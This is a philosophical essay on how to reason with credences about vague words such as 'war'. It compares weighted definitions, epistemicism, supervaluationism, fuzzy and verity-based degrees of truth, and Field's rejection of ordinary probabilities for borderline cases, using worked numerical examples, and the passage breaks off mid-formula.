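One remark is too little evidence to give a definition zero weight, because the speaker may have exaggerated or misheard the number of deaths. Suppose the speaker says "war" 90% of the time when a conflict fits their definition and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The last column of this table shows the result of multiplying each definition's weight by 0.9 if the conflict fits it, or by 0.1 if it doesn't, and then rescaling.

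| | Before the remark | After it, if the speaker never errs | After it, with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on any armed force | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Weight on 25 deaths | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Weight on 1,000 deaths | 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Weight on a declaration | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Credence in war between C and D | 0.122 | 0.21 | 0.192 |

The small leftover weights matter if the speaker later denies that an undeclared conflict with 300 deaths was a war. Without an allowance for error, that denial would rule out both remaining definitions and leave the reasoner with none. With the 10% allowance, the denial exactly cancels the earlier remark, and the weights return to 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1.

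*Vagueness, Probability, and Linguistic Representation* gives an example of the same kind of learning, based on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of assertion. A listener is unsure whether "optometrist" means an eye doctor or a plumber, and whether "I" refers to the speaker or the listener. The listener knows that John is an eye doctor, and that the listener is neither an eye doctor nor a plumber. When John says "I am an optometrist", the remark is true in only one of the four possible languages, so the listener learns what both words mean but nothing new about John.

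More often, a remark carries both kinds of information. Suppose the reasoner knows nothing about last year's events and hears from a speaker who makes no errors that A and B were at war. Dividing each product in the first table by 0.122 gives new weights of about 0.49, 0.37, 0.13 and 0.01. Loose definitions gain weight relative to strict ones because events satisfy them more easily. The reasoner's credence that at least 1,000 people died also rises, from 0.04 to about 0.30.

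### One definition for the whole sentence

It would be natural to give "A and B will be at war, and so will C and D" a credence of 0.122 × 0.122, or 0.0149, since the two pairs have nothing to do with each other. That is too low. The conflicts are independent once the definition is fixed, but the word "war" has to mean the same thing in both halves of the sentence. The reasoner should therefore square the chance under each definition first and average afterwards:

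0.2 × 0.30² + 0.3 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.04² + 0.1 × 0.01² = 0.0254

Most of this comes from the any-force definition, under which both halves are fairly likely. Both are very unlikely under a strict definition. Learning that A and B were at war would be evidence that the definition is loose, so it would raise the credence that C and D were at war to 0.0254 / 0.122, or about 0.208.

The error grows quickly in sentences about more events. Suppose there were ten undeclared clashes with 60 deaths each, and each has a credence of 0.5 of being a war. They are alike in every way that matters, so either all ten were wars or none was, and "all ten were wars" also has a credence of 0.5. Treating the clashes as independent would give 0.5 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.001.

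The computational linguist Guy Emerson (2020) describes an extreme form of this problem in *Linguists Who Use Probabilistic Models Love Them*. In an earlier model, "everything is red" was true only if each thing was red with probability 1, and "something is red" was false only if each thing was red with probability 0. The model never gave a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so "everything is red" was false and "something is red" was true whatever the things looked like.

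Emerson's remedy was to treat a vague word as a distribution over precise predicates, an idea he credits to Lassiter's *Vagueness as Probabilistic Linguistic Knowledge* (2011). The model fixes one precise predicate, computes whether the whole sentence is true under it, and only then averages over predicates. If the world contains a single object, which is red with probability p, then "everything is red" and "something is red" are both true with probability p, as they should be.

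The rule applies only when the word has the same meaning throughout a sentence. In "Congress called it a war and the tribunal called it a war", the two bodies may be using different definitions, so the reasoner needs separate weights for each body.

### How much of the uncertainty is about meaning

A reasoner might have a credence of 0.5 in "war" because a coin toss will decide whether two armies fight a full, declared war, or because a fully documented clash with 60 deaths counts as a war under some definitions but not others. More information about events could resolve the first uncertainty, but only a decision about what "war" means could resolve the second.

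Variance can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question with credence p, the variance is p × (1 − p), which is 0 when the answer is certain and peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. For war between A and B next year, it is 0.122 × 0.878 = 0.107.

Suppose first that the reasoner finds out which definition applies. Its credence becomes 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 or 0.01, and the weighted average of the remaining variance is 0.097. Settling the definition would remove only about 0.0105, or 10% of the total variance. This reduction equals the gap between 0.0254 and 0.0149 because the reduction and the gap both measure how much the chance of war varies from one definition to another.

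Now suppose the reasoner learns the facts first. Assume that the two states would declare war only in a year with at least 1,000 deaths. The year then has five possible outcomes.

| What happens | Chance | Credence in "war" once this is known |
|---|---|---|
| No armed force | 0.70 | 0 |
| Fighting with fewer than 25 deaths | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 25 to 999 deaths | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| At least 1,000 deaths, no declaration | 0.03 | 0.9 |
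| At least 1,000 deaths and a declaration | 0.01 | 1 |

The average credence is still 0.122, but the average remaining variance is 0.054. So about half of the original uncertainty would remain even with a perfect record of the year, and all of that remaining uncertainty is about what "war" means.

The figures of 10% and 51% are answers to different questions. Settling the definition today would barely change the forecast, because war is unlikely by every definition on the list. But if shooting starts, people who haven't agreed on a definition can expect to argue a lot about what to call it.

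### What the weights could be probabilities of

None of these calculations depends on what the weights represent. Iacona and Iaquinto (2025) prove in *Quantitative supervaluationism* that the values of sentences obey the rules of probability for any set of weights that add up to 1. A sentence's value is the total weight of the definitions that make it true. A logical truth is true under every definition, so its value is 1. If two sentences can't be true together, no definition makes both true, so the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their values.

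That freedom is useful to people who build models. *Bayesian Inference Semantics for Natural Language* (Bernardy, Blanck and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that assigns probabilities to inferences in English, and leaves open whether enough information could ever settle where a word's boundary lies. A reasoner with a credence of 0.5 in "A and B were at war" can still reasonably ask what it is 50% confident of, and there are at least five possible answers.

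| What the weight on a definition is | What 0.5 means after the clash with 60 deaths | What would change the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The credence that this speaker has it in mind | Even odds that the clash fits what the speaker means | Asking the speaker |
| The credence that the resolver will apply it | Even odds of a ruling of Yes | Published rules and past rulings |
| The share of competent speakers who use it | Half of them would call the clash a war | A survey |
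| The credence that it gives the true boundary | Even odds that the clash was a war, though nobody can find out | Evidence about how the whole community uses the word |
| Its share of a measure, with no unknown fact behind it | The clash is halfway between clearly a war and clearly not one | A different account of what fixes meaning |

**The speaker's meaning** fits the optometrist best of the five, and it justifies the large change in the weights after one remark. It works less well for vague words, because hardly anyone who says "war" has a number of deaths in mind. A set of slides, *Some questions about vagueness and metalinguistic uncertainty*, objects that vague words resist precision in a way that unknown quantities don't. It sounds bizarre to say that a $4.00 cup of coffee is expensive but a $3.99 cup isn't. If speakers had a definite threshold that listeners were trying to guess,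 a sentence like that should sometimes be helpful.

Lassiter's account leaves some doubt about whether there is a correct language to guess. He assumes for simplicity that people in each possible world speak one perfectly precise language, but adds that the assumption isn't necessary. *Vagueness, Probability, and Linguistic Representation* rejects the claim that a conversation takes place in a single such language, and holds that there is always a range of contenders. A probability is normally the probability that something is true, so if no single language is the language of the conversation, it is unclear what it means to give one of the contenders a probability of 0.4.

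**The resolver's ruling.** A ruling is an event, so people can bet on it and score the forecasts. The reasoner needs only the chance of a Yes ruling for each way the year might go, not a list of definitions. But the credence no longer expresses a view about war. A trader could be sure that the Maduro raid was an invasion and just as sure that Polymarket would rule that it wasn't. The calculation for pairs of countries also becomes less reliable, because a resolver may treat two similar cases differently.

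**Shares of usage.** If 40% of competent speakers use the 1,000-death definition, its weight is 0.4, and 0.122 is the expected share of speakers who will say next year that A and B are at war. A good survey could measure the weights. One more person calling the clash a war hardly changes them, so the forecast for C and D stays at 0.122, whereas it rose to 0.21 under the speaker reading. If the reasoner knows only that a speaker is competent, the shares are sensible starting weights for that speaker, and the two readings agree. Bernardy and colleagues describe a related view held by their co-author, the linguist Shalom Lappin. In his view, people learn a word from others' examples, and when they meet a new case, they estimate how likely competent speakers would be to apply the word to it.

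### Epistemicism and the unknown boundary

Epistemicists think that the clash with 60 deaths either was a war or wasn't, and that nobody can know which. Williamson, the view's best-known defender, holds that vagueness requires no change to classical logic and no exception to bivalence. *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* sums up his position as the claim that a language has exactly one correct sharp interpretation.

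*Williamson on Epistemicism* (Dorr 2005) sets out a short argument that we are ignorant of something in borderline cases. Take the sentence "TW is thin", where TW is a borderline case, and suppose it is either true or false. We don't know that TW is thin, and we don't know that TW isn't, so there is something we don't know. Williamson thinks the only way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that the sentence is true or false, which would mean tampering with logic.

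Williamson also explains why the ignorance can't be removed. A word's meaning depends on how people use it, and a tiny change in use would move its boundary without anyone noticing. If the boundary for "war" is at 58 deaths, with everything else held fixed, someone who believes that the clash with 60 deaths was a war is right. But had English speakers used the word very slightly differently, the boundary might have been 62, and the same person would have said the same sentence and been wrong. Williamson holds that knowledge has to be safe from errors that could so easily have happened, so a true belief about a borderline case isn't knowledge. A belief that a conflict with a million deaths was a war is safe, because no small change in use would make it false.

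Bayesians can most easily accept the reading on which exactly one definition is correct, because the weights are then credences in rival hypotheses. An all-knowing agent would have a credence of 0 or 1 in every statement, even a borderline one such as "limited strikes are a war", for which it had seemed to have no definite credence.

If the whole community's use fixes the boundary of "war" and speakers can't detect where it lies, one speaker's verdict on a borderline clash is poor evidence, and the reasoner should update only slightly on it. Suppose people say "war" in such cases 55% of the time when it is the right word and 45% of the time when it isn't. After one such remark, the weights on the definitions become 0.22, 0.33, 0.36 and 0.09, and the forecast for C and D rises only from 0.122 to about 0.131.

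The usual objection is that nothing could put the boundary at 58 rather than 59. *Vague So Untrue* argues that the facts that determine meaning, including how people use a word and their causal contact with the things it describes, don't single out one property as the meaning of "red". If so, there is no hidden definition for the weights to be about. The philosopher Crispin Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, calls the defences of epistemicism resourceful but "merely tours de force", and thinks philosophers must keep looking for a coherent account on which borderline cases really are indeterminate.

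In *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, Dorr (2003) considers whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full". People are reluctant to answer yes or no, just as they are when asked whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy. They lack information about the galaxy, but someone who knew everything relevant about the glass would still not want to answer. This is an observation about how borderline questions seem, and an epistemicist can reply that the relevant facts include where "pretty full" begins.

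### Supervaluationism with a measure

Supervaluationists deny that any one sharp definition is correct. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), the philosopher Kit Fine describes the meaning of a vague word as under-determined, because what people have settled about it doesn't decide every case.

The theory then considers all the admissible sharpenings, the candidate definitions compatible with what the word already means. A sentence is true, or "supertrue", if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. In Kennedy's example, Mercury is close to the sun, Pluto isn't, and whether the Earth is close depends on the sharpening. If the four definitions of "war" are the admissible ones, it is true that a declared war with 1,000 deaths is a war, and neither true nor false that the clash with 60 deaths is one.

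Supervaluationism on its own gives a Bayesian no basis for assigning different credences to borderline cases, because it treats them all as undecided. A conflict that meets three of the definitions has the same status as a conflict that meets one. *Degree supervaluational logic* (Williams 2010) examines a version that adds a measure over the sharpenings, the ways of making a term precise, like Lewis's measure over delineations. A sentence that is true on 90% of the sharpenings, by that measure, is determinate to degree 0.9. The matching rule for belief is that a person's credence in a sentence should equal its degree of determinacy, so it should be 0.5 in a typical borderline case.

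The obvious measure is the proportion of definitions that a case satisfies, but this depends on how finely someone divides up the definitions. The clash with 60 deaths satisfies two of the four. If we add thresholds of 100, 250 and 500 deaths, it satisfies two of seven, and its degree falls from 0.5 to 0.29. With infinitely many sharpenings, it isn't clear that counting proportions makes sense. Williams also considers a measure based on how well sets of sharpenings fit the facts that determine meaning, but warns that any such construction is likely to be controversial.

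A measure can also force comparisons that seem unjustified, a problem that worried Kamp, according to Kennedy. If Smith is much better than Jones at mathematics but Jones is more quick-witted, a measure could make "Smith is clever" truer than "Jones is clever" just because the gap in mathematics is large. Similarly, the weights above give 0.5 to an undeclared clash with 60 deaths and 0.1 to a declared war in which nobody fires a shot, though each satisfies definitions that the other fails. For words like "clever", Kamp preferred a stricter rule, under which one thing has more of a quality than another only if it qualifies on every completion where the other does and on some where the other doesn't. By that rule, neither conflict is more of a war than the other.

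If no unknown fact lies behind the weights, 0.5 must measure something other than ignorance, and Iacona and Iaquinto offer two interpretations. A sentence's "verity" is its degree of truth, and its "credibility" is the degree to which someone ought to accept it. The two can differ when people are wrong or unsure about which sharpenings a word allows. Credibility fits both epistemicism and the opposite view, that vague sentences are never true or false. A reasoner can therefore use the weights to guide its beliefs without deciding which theory of truth is right.

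Lawry (2015), in *Borderlines and Probabilities of Borderlines*, argues that a probability over precise boundaries can represent vagueness that comes from uncertainty about a language's conventions, but not vagueness in which "borderline" is itself a recognised status. Someone who knows Ethel's exact height may be certain that she is borderline short, and a reasoner may likewise be certain that a clash was a borderline war. A credence of 0.5 that the clash was a war doesn't distinguish this certainty from not knowing which side of a sharp line the clash falls on. Lawry therefore adds a third truth value and keeps probability for what people don't know.

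### Why contested definitions are harder than misheard words

The weighted model works well when a listener isn't sure whether a caller said "war" or "wall". The caller knows which word they said and can settle the question by repeating it.

Contested concepts are different because the parties already understand each other. A critic of Vance could accept that by "war" he meant active shooting at that moment, assign that definition a probability of 1, and still think he was wrong to deny that the fighting with Iran was a war. If the probabilities only describe what a speaker means, then Vance and the critic are both right in their own senses of the word and don't disagree. Gallie argued that people in such disputes do disagree and know that they do.

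Knowing what share of speakers uses each definition doesn't help much either. Someone who learns that 70% of speakers favor a rival definition hasn't learned that their own is mistaken. Campaigners for an unpopular definition often begin by admitting that most people use another.

Epistemicists treat the disagreement as real, since they think the word has a single shared meaning and at most one side can be right about it. But that side would be right because of a pattern of usage too fine for anyone to detect, while the two sides are arguing about other things, such as who deserves blame and which laws apply. If the two sides use the word differently enough, epistemicists may also have to say that each side has its own meaning, which again leaves no real disagreement.

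Supervaluationists need a list of admissible sharpenings, or acceptable ways to make a term precise, and people who disagree about what war is can also disagree about what belongs on that list. Someone who believes that only states can wage war thinks a definition that includes civil wars is wrong, not just another acceptable sharpening, and would give it no weight. A reasoner who gives it a weight of 0.3 has rejected that person's view. This may be reasonable, but it means the weights can't be a neutral summary of the dispute.

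Predicting the resolver survives best, because a ruling arrives whether or not anyone agrees with it.

A reasoner who wants the weights to reflect the dispute itself could treat them as credences about which definition people *ought* to use. Arguments about protecting prisoners or counting casualties honestly would then be evidence, as the parties assume. This approach requires a best definition, but Carnap's view suggests that a definition is best only for a particular purpose. If their purposes differ, a lawyer could give "that was a war" a credence near 1 and a statistician one near 0 for the same clash, without either being wrong about what happened.

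## Treating truth as a matter of degree

A degree theorist would say that "A and B were at war" is partly true after nine days of strikes and 340 deaths. On this view, the sentence is truer than it would be after a single border shooting and less true than after a year of full-scale fighting. A reasoner who spreads weight over several definitions usually assumes that there is a further fact to discover, such as what the speaker meant or where the boundary lies. The degree theorist thinks there may be no such fact, so a reasoner can know that the sentence is only partly true without missing any information.

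### Why a borderline war might be partly a war

The best argument for this view starts from how little difference one death makes to whether a conflict is a war. It comes from the philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith, who wrote *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008). Williams (2011) explains in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of the book, that Smith thinks a word is vague when it meets a condition of closeness. If two things are very similar in the respects that matter for the word, applying it to one must be about as true as applying it to the other. For example, if two conflicts are alike except that one had 400 deaths and the other 401, "that was a war" should be about equally true of both.

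In a row of conflicts whose death tolls rise one at a time from one to a million, "this is a war" is about as true of each conflict as of the next. If every statement is either true or false, two statements can be about as true as each other only if both are true or both are false. Either every conflict in the row would then be a war or none would, which is the sorites paradox. If truth instead comes in degrees from 0 to 1, neighbouring conflicts can differ slightly, and these differences can add up to the difference between false and true. War doesn't begin at any particular death, so there is no hidden boundary for anyone to be ignorant of.

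Epistemicists can reply that small differences sometimes matter a great deal, as one vote does in a close election. But elections have a rule that makes one vote decisive, and nobody has laid down such a rule for "war".

If truth comes in degrees, a bigger war still need not be more truly a war. Williamson objected to one version of this view by pointing out that an angle of 30 degrees is more acute than one of 60 degrees, although both are plainly acute. Iacona and Iaquinto reply that a theory of degrees can count it as wholly true that each angle is acute. Similarly, "that was a war" can be true to degree 1 of both the First World War and the Korean War, although the First World War was far larger.

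### Zadeh's fuzzy sets

The standard mathematics comes from the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who introduced fuzzy sets in 1965. Each thing has a degree of membership in a fuzzy set, from 0 to 1, instead of being either in or out as with an ordinary set. If the nine days of strikes belong to the set of wars to degree 0.62, then "that was a war" is true to degree 0.62.

Zadeh's rules give the degree of a combined statement from the degrees of its parts. If P has degree x and Q has degree y:

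- "not P" has degree 1 − x
- "P and Q" has the smaller of x and y (the min rule)
- "P or Q" has the larger of x and y (the max rule)

Suppose "the fighting was long" has degree 0.1. Then "it was a war and it was long" has degree 0.1, "it was a war or it was long" has degree 0.62, and "it wasn't a war" has degree 0.38. If every value is 0 or 1, the rules give the same results as ordinary logic.

The min rule calculates the degree of truth of "A and B" from the degrees of A and B alone, but the probability of "A and B" also depends on how A and B are related. If two statements each have probability 0.5, the probability that both are true is 0 when they are "heads" and "tails" on a single toss, and 0.5 when they are the same statement twice.

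In 1968 Zadeh brought probability back in, for events that are themselves fuzzy, such as tomorrow's being a warm day. He defined the probability of a fuzzy event as its expected degree of membership. With P(v) for the probability of outcome v and m(v) for the degree to which v belongs to the event:

P(event) = Σ P(v) × m(v), adding over all outcomes v

### Belief as expected truth

Smith uses the same sum as an account of belief, in which a person's degree of belief in a statement should be its expected degree of truth. If the statement is wholly true or wholly false in every possible world, the result is an ordinary probability. If the person knows all the relevant facts, only one world is left, and the degree of belief equals the degree of truth in that world.

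Smith wants a single number because he takes a degree of belief to be the strength of a tendency to act as if the statement were true. Someone facing a barking dog may be unsure both what it will do and how much aggression makes a dog "dangerous". But they can't back away slowly and run at the same time, so the two kinds of doubt have to combine into one tendency to act as if the dog were dangerous.

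Suppose A and B have fought for nine days and early reports disagree about how many people have died. The degrees in this table are invented.

| Deaths | Credence | Degree to which it was a war | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.150 |
| 340 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.186 |
| 1,500 | 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.188 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.524 |

Someone who believes in a hidden threshold can reach the same figure. They would put a weight of 0.30 on thresholds of up to 60 deaths, 0.32 on thresholds from 61 to 340, 0.32 on thresholds from 341 to 1,500, and 0.06 on anything higher. The fighting is certain to meet a threshold in the lowest group. It has a chance of 0.5 of meeting one in the next group, then 0.2, then 0. The weighted sum is:

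0.30 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.32 × 0.2 + 0.06 × 0 = 0.524

The two calculations agree because each weight is how much the degree rises from one row of the table to the next. For a single statement such as "that was a war", anyone can convert degrees that rise with the number of deaths into weights on thresholds, and back again, as long as the weights stay the same however the facts turn out. So an answer of 0.524 doesn't show whether a forecaster believes in degrees of truth or in an unknown definition.

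### Where the two numbers come apart

Combined statements can separate the two views. Take "A and B were at war and they weren't". By Zadeh's rules its degree is 0.30 if 60 people died, 0.38 if 340 died and 0.06 if 1,500 died, so its expected truth is:

0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.38 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.276

A weighted sum over sharp definitions can never give that answer. Every sharp definition makes the statement false, so the sum is 0 whatever the weights are.

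The min rule can also fail without any "not" in the sentence. With the weights on four definitions used earlier, an undeclared clash with 60 deaths scored 0.5 and a declared war in which nobody fired a shot scored 0.1. None of the four definitions counts both as wars, so "both were wars" should score 0, but the min rule gives it 0.1. The two methods agree if the definitions are all thresholds on one scale. For conflicts with 60 and 340 deaths, any threshold low enough to count the first as a war also counts the second, so "both were wars" scores 0.30 by either method.

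Lawry (2014), in *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases*, works out what sort of uncertainty would produce all of Zadeh's rules. The definitions have to sort conflicts into clear wars, clear non-wars and borderline cases. A statement's degree of truth is the average of the probability that it is clearly true and the probability that it isn't clearly false.

Suppose the reasoner is unsure only how wide the borderline zone is. It has credence 0.24 that the zone is narrow, which would make the nine days a clear war, and 0.76 that the zone is wide, which would make them borderline. The probability that "that was a war" is clearly true is 0.24, the probability that it isn't clearly false is 1, and the midpoint is 0.62. "It was a war and it wasn't" is clearly false if the zone is narrow and borderline if the zone is wide. The probability that it is clearly true is therefore 0, the probability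 that it isn't clearly false is 0.76, and the midpoint is 0.38, the value the min rule gives.

So Zadeh's numbers can come from probabilities, provided that a contradiction about a borderline case is also borderline. Lawry acknowledges that this assumption is contentious, though there is some evidence that ordinary speakers are more willing to accept contradictions about borderline cases. If definitions are sharp, the min and max rules hold for only part of the language.

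### Edgington's verities

Iacona and Iaquinto repeat Williamson's example of someone drifting off to sleep. At some moment "he is awake" and "he is asleep" are equally true, perhaps to degree 0.5. The min rule then makes "he is awake and he is asleep" also true to degree 0.5, although being awake excludes being asleep.

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington avoids this result by keeping degrees and dropping the min and max rules. She calls her degrees "verities", meaning degrees of closeness to clear truth, and they have the structure of probabilities. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, sets out how they combine. The verity of "not P" is still 1 minus the verity of P. For "and", Edgington uses a conditional verity, which is the value Q would have if people decided to count P as definitely true:

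v(P and Q) = v(P) × v(Q given P)

"It was a war" might have a verity of 0.30 for a conflict with 60 deaths and 0.62 for one with 340 deaths that is otherwise identical. If people decided to count the smaller one as a war, they would have to count the larger one too, so the conditional verity of "the larger one was a war", given that the smaller one was, is 1. "Both were wars" then gets 0.30 × 1 = 0.30. "The smaller one was a war and the larger one wasn't" gets 0.30 × 0 = 0, which seems right. Zadeh's rules give that second sentence the smaller of 0.30 and 0.38 (1 − 0.62), which is 0.30. It is hard to believe that the sentence is as true as "both were wars".

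Edgington also has an account of the sorites paradox. Each step of the argument can be written as "it isn't the case that n deaths fall short of a war while n + 1 deaths make one". If the verity of "that was a war" rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 1,000 deaths, each step has a verity of 0.999. In a valid argument, the conclusion's verity can fall short of 1 by as much as the sum of the premises' shortfalls. A thousand shortfalls of 0.001 add up to 1, so valid reasoning from almost perfectly true premises can reach a wholly false conclusion.

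Keefe objects that this explains only the long version of the argument. The short version relies on the general premise that one more death never makes a war. That premise looks just as convincing as the single steps, but it has a verity of 0 because some step must fail wherever people draw the line. Edgington treats the long version as basic, which Keefe finds psychologically implausible, since nobody surveys a thousand steps before accepting the general claim. People accept each step because they already think that one more death is too little to matter. The objection is good, and adopting the min rule doesn't remove it. Some versions of fuzzy logic do make the general premise nearly true, but then a two-premise argument leads from near-truths to a falsehood.

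Degrees of truth that behave like probabilities can be formally identical to weights on definitions. Edgington suggested picturing a verity as the proportion of ways of making the language precise that make the sentence true. If the weights match the verities, expected verity equals the weighted sum for every sentence, including the combined sentences for which Zadeh's rules and the weights gave different results.

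Verity still differs from credence, because a conditional verity gives the result of deciding to count something as a war, whereas a conditional credence gives the result of learning that it was one. If a speaker calls the clash with 60 deaths a war, a reasoner who is guessing at the speaker's definition should change the weights it gives to the possible definitions. A reasoner who thinks the clash has a verity of 0.30 has no reason to change that number, because the speaker has made a choice that the language leaves open.

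A probability and a degree of truth can also call for different actions, even when they are the same number. In an example of Edgington's, someone wants coffee and would accept tea as second best. It is worth visiting a colleague who is equally likely to serve either, but probably not one who serves a drink halfway between the two, though "this is coffee" scores 0.5 in both cases. This is a problem for Smith, whose formula combines probability and degree of truth into one number. He also thinks that people shouldn't bet on borderline statements, since nothing would settle the bet, so even on his account a person has to know where a 0.5 came from before acting on it.

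Edgington left open where verities come from. Decock and Douven (2017) suggest that they derive from how a person's concepts relate to each other, in a theory that represents concepts spatially. They argue that such verities would plausibly have the structure of probabilities. Edgington denies that verities are new truth values, and suggests that her account and the classical true-or-false account are compatible descriptions of the same phenomenon. *Verities and truth-values* rejects that suggestion because classical semantics conflicts with plausible principles about how the two accounts fit together.

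### Ngo and Wentworth on fuzzy truth

A version of this dispute took place on LessWrong, an online forum where many readers take Bayesian reasoning for granted. Ngo (2024), in *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, rejected the assumption that ideal reasoning uses statements that are either true or false. The essay gave four reasons for allowing degrees of truth: vagueness, approximation, dependence on context, and the fact that some sentences make more sense than others. "There's a grocery store 500 meters away" may be roughly true but strictly false. "There's water in the refrigerator" is true if the water in an eggplant's cells counts, but not in the sense that matters to a thirsty person.

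Ngo didn't recommend adopting fuzzy logic wholesale, and admitted that nobody can yet define the truth values. Ngo's second claim was that people should reason with models (structures that describe some part of the world) rather than with separate statements. A spherical model of the Earth, judged as a whole, is closer to the truth than a flat one. But it implies that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from the centre, and that statement, taken alone, rules out mountains.

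John Wentworth, another researcher, replied in the comments that fuzzy values were "a step in the wrong direction". He argued that the useful question about the grocery store is how far off the distance might be, which is measured in metres rather than in degrees of truth. For words like "large", he thought a single degree of truth hides the fact that people interpret them differently in different contexts.

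Ngo then asked about a friend who predicts that humanity will be extinct in a hundred years. The friend has never considered whether "extinct" covers people who have engineered themselves into a new species or uploaded their minds to computers, so there is no fact about whether the prediction included either case. Wentworth answered that a Bayesian model can contain a variable for the meaning of the sentence, and that the reasoner can remain uncertain about its value even after learning the complete physical state of the world.

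Wentworth's example was a simple model of a gas, in which the temperature determines how widely the particles' velocities vary. A reasoner who knows every velocity can estimate the temperature very closely, but a little uncertainty remains. The model contains only the particles, so no further observation could remove that uncertainty. Likewise, a reasoner with a perfect record of the nine days could still have a credence of 0.62 in "A and B were at war".

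This shows that the mathematics of probability allows uncertainty that no data would remove, but not what the 0.62 is a probability *of*. Wentworth's answer was that the variables in a reasoner's model don't have to represent any particular thing in the world. But then the 0.62 is hard to tell apart from one of Edgington's verities, which also obey the rules of probability and have no hidden fact behind them.

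In 2025, Ngo regretted having opened with fuzzy truth. Ngo wrote that most formal accounts of it "seem pretty useless" and that the main point had been about models. Ngo thought that once people reason in models, it is hard to avoid giving the models something like degrees of truth. For the nine days, this suggests keeping a detailed model of the forces, aims and casualties, and treating "war" as a rough summary of that model.

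Ngo still held that vagueness doesn't follow the laws of probability. Suppose Wentworth gives "the Earth is a sphere" a credence of at least 0.8 to allow for vagueness, and is certain that every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre. Wentworth must then give at least 0.8 to the clearly false claim that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre.

The argument works only if the standard for "sphere" changes partway through. The Earth is a sphere only on a loose standard, but the points on a sphere's surface are exactly equally far from its centre only on a strict one. Neither standard makes both premises true, so a reasoner who fixes one meaning for the whole argument and then averages over the meanings gives the conclusion a credence of 0. Ngo expected clever ways around the example but doubted that they would address the core issue. This one answers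 the example but doesn't affect Ngo's case for models.

### Whether 0.62 is too exact

Many critics find it absurd that "A and B were at war" could be true to degree 0.62 rather than 0.63. Degree theorists can't easily dismiss this objection, because they make the same one against the exact boundary that epistemicists posit.

Smith answers with a theory called fuzzy plurivaluationism. The way people use "war" rules out many assignments of degrees, such as any that gives 0.1 to a conflict with a million deaths, but it leaves many others, and none of these is uniquely correct. On one acceptable assignment the nine days were a war to degree 0.62, and on another to degree 0.55. Someone who writes 0.62 has picked one of these assignments to work with and hasn't discovered an exact fact about the conflict.

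Supervaluationists also allow many acceptable interpretations, but theirs are sharp. Smith prefers fuzzy ones because every sharp interpretation violates closeness, in that "this is a war" jumps from false to true between two nearly identical conflicts.

This answer deals with the exactness, but it leaves the reasoner without a single number. Suppose the acceptable degrees of truth for 340 deaths range from 0.55 to 0.70 and the other figures in the earlier table stay fixed. The expected truth of "that was a war" then ranges from about 0.50 to 0.55, and the theory provides no basis for preferring one figure in that range.

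The expected-truth formula also has difficulty with two people who know everything about the nine days but still disagree because one applies the word "war" more generously. If the language and the facts fix the degree of truth at 0.62, the formula gives both people a degree of belief of 0.62. Ordinary Bayesian theory lets people disagree about how likely each possible world is, but these two have ruled out every world except one. They can disagree only about the degree of truth, which the formula takes as given.

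The philosopher John MacFarlane's "fuzzy epistemicism" leaves room for such disagreements. In *Papers*, an annotated list of his publications, he describes this 2010 proposal as a hybrid in which statements have many possible degrees of truth and people can be ignorant of which degree a statement has. Fuzzy logic governs the degrees, and ordinary probability governs the ignorance. One person might have a credence of 0.4 that a statement's degree of truth is 0.5 and a credence of 0.6 that it is 0.7, for an average of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62. A more generous person could put all their credence on 0.7. If they are also unsure how many people died, each of them calculates such an average for every possible death toll, then averages the results, weighted by how likely each toll is.

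This view still leaves a hidden fact, because it replaces the unknown number of deaths at which war begins with an unknown exact degree of truth. A critic can ask what makes that degree 0.7 rather than 0.71. MacFarlane can reply, as Williamson does about sharp boundaries, that usage fixes the degree in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. That position is coherent, but it gives up the main attraction of degrees for someone who turned to them because nothing about the nine days seemed hidden.

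MacFarlane later developed a different account, in papers from 2016 and 2020. On this account, vagueness is indecision about where to draw lines, and a vague assertion expresses both a belief about the world and a plan for using the word. Someone who calls the nine days a war reports that the fighting was fairly serious and proposes to draw the line low enough to include it.

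## Rejecting ordinary probabilities for borderline cases

Suppose a reasoner knows everything about a clash that killed 60 people and is certain that it is a borderline case of war. Under the weighted definitions, the reasoner has a credence of 0.5 in "A and B were at war" and 0.5 in "they weren't". The philosophers Hartry Field and Stephen Schiffer both think an ordinary probability of 0.5 misdescribes this reasoner. Field would give both statements a credence of 0. Schiffer would allow 0.5 for each, but as a different kind of belief that follows different rules.

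### Field's argument for no credence either way

Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, responds to an argument of Williamson's that every question has a factual answer. Applied to the clash, it runs:

- The clash was a war or it wasn't.
- If it was a war, it is a determinate fact that it was.
- If it wasn't a war, it is a determinate fact that it wasn't.
- Therefore there is a determinate fact about whether the clash was a war.

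Field finds the conclusion unbelievable. There are facts about the inside of a black hole that no one can discover, and a physicist can sensibly wonder about them. But Field thinks someone who knows all about the clash is misguided to keep wondering whether it was really a war.

The obvious response is to deny the opening premise that the clash either was or wasn't a war, which is an instance of the law of excluded middle. In 2000 Field preferred to keep the law, because there are many rival logics without it and, since almost any word might be vague, people would have to use one of them nearly everywhere. He therefore had to explain how someone can be sure of the premise yet think it misguided to speculate about whether the clash was a war.

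His explanation is that the reasoner withholds credence from both answers. Let P be an ordinary probability function and Q the reasoner's actual degrees of belief. Then:

Q(war) = P(it is determinately a war)

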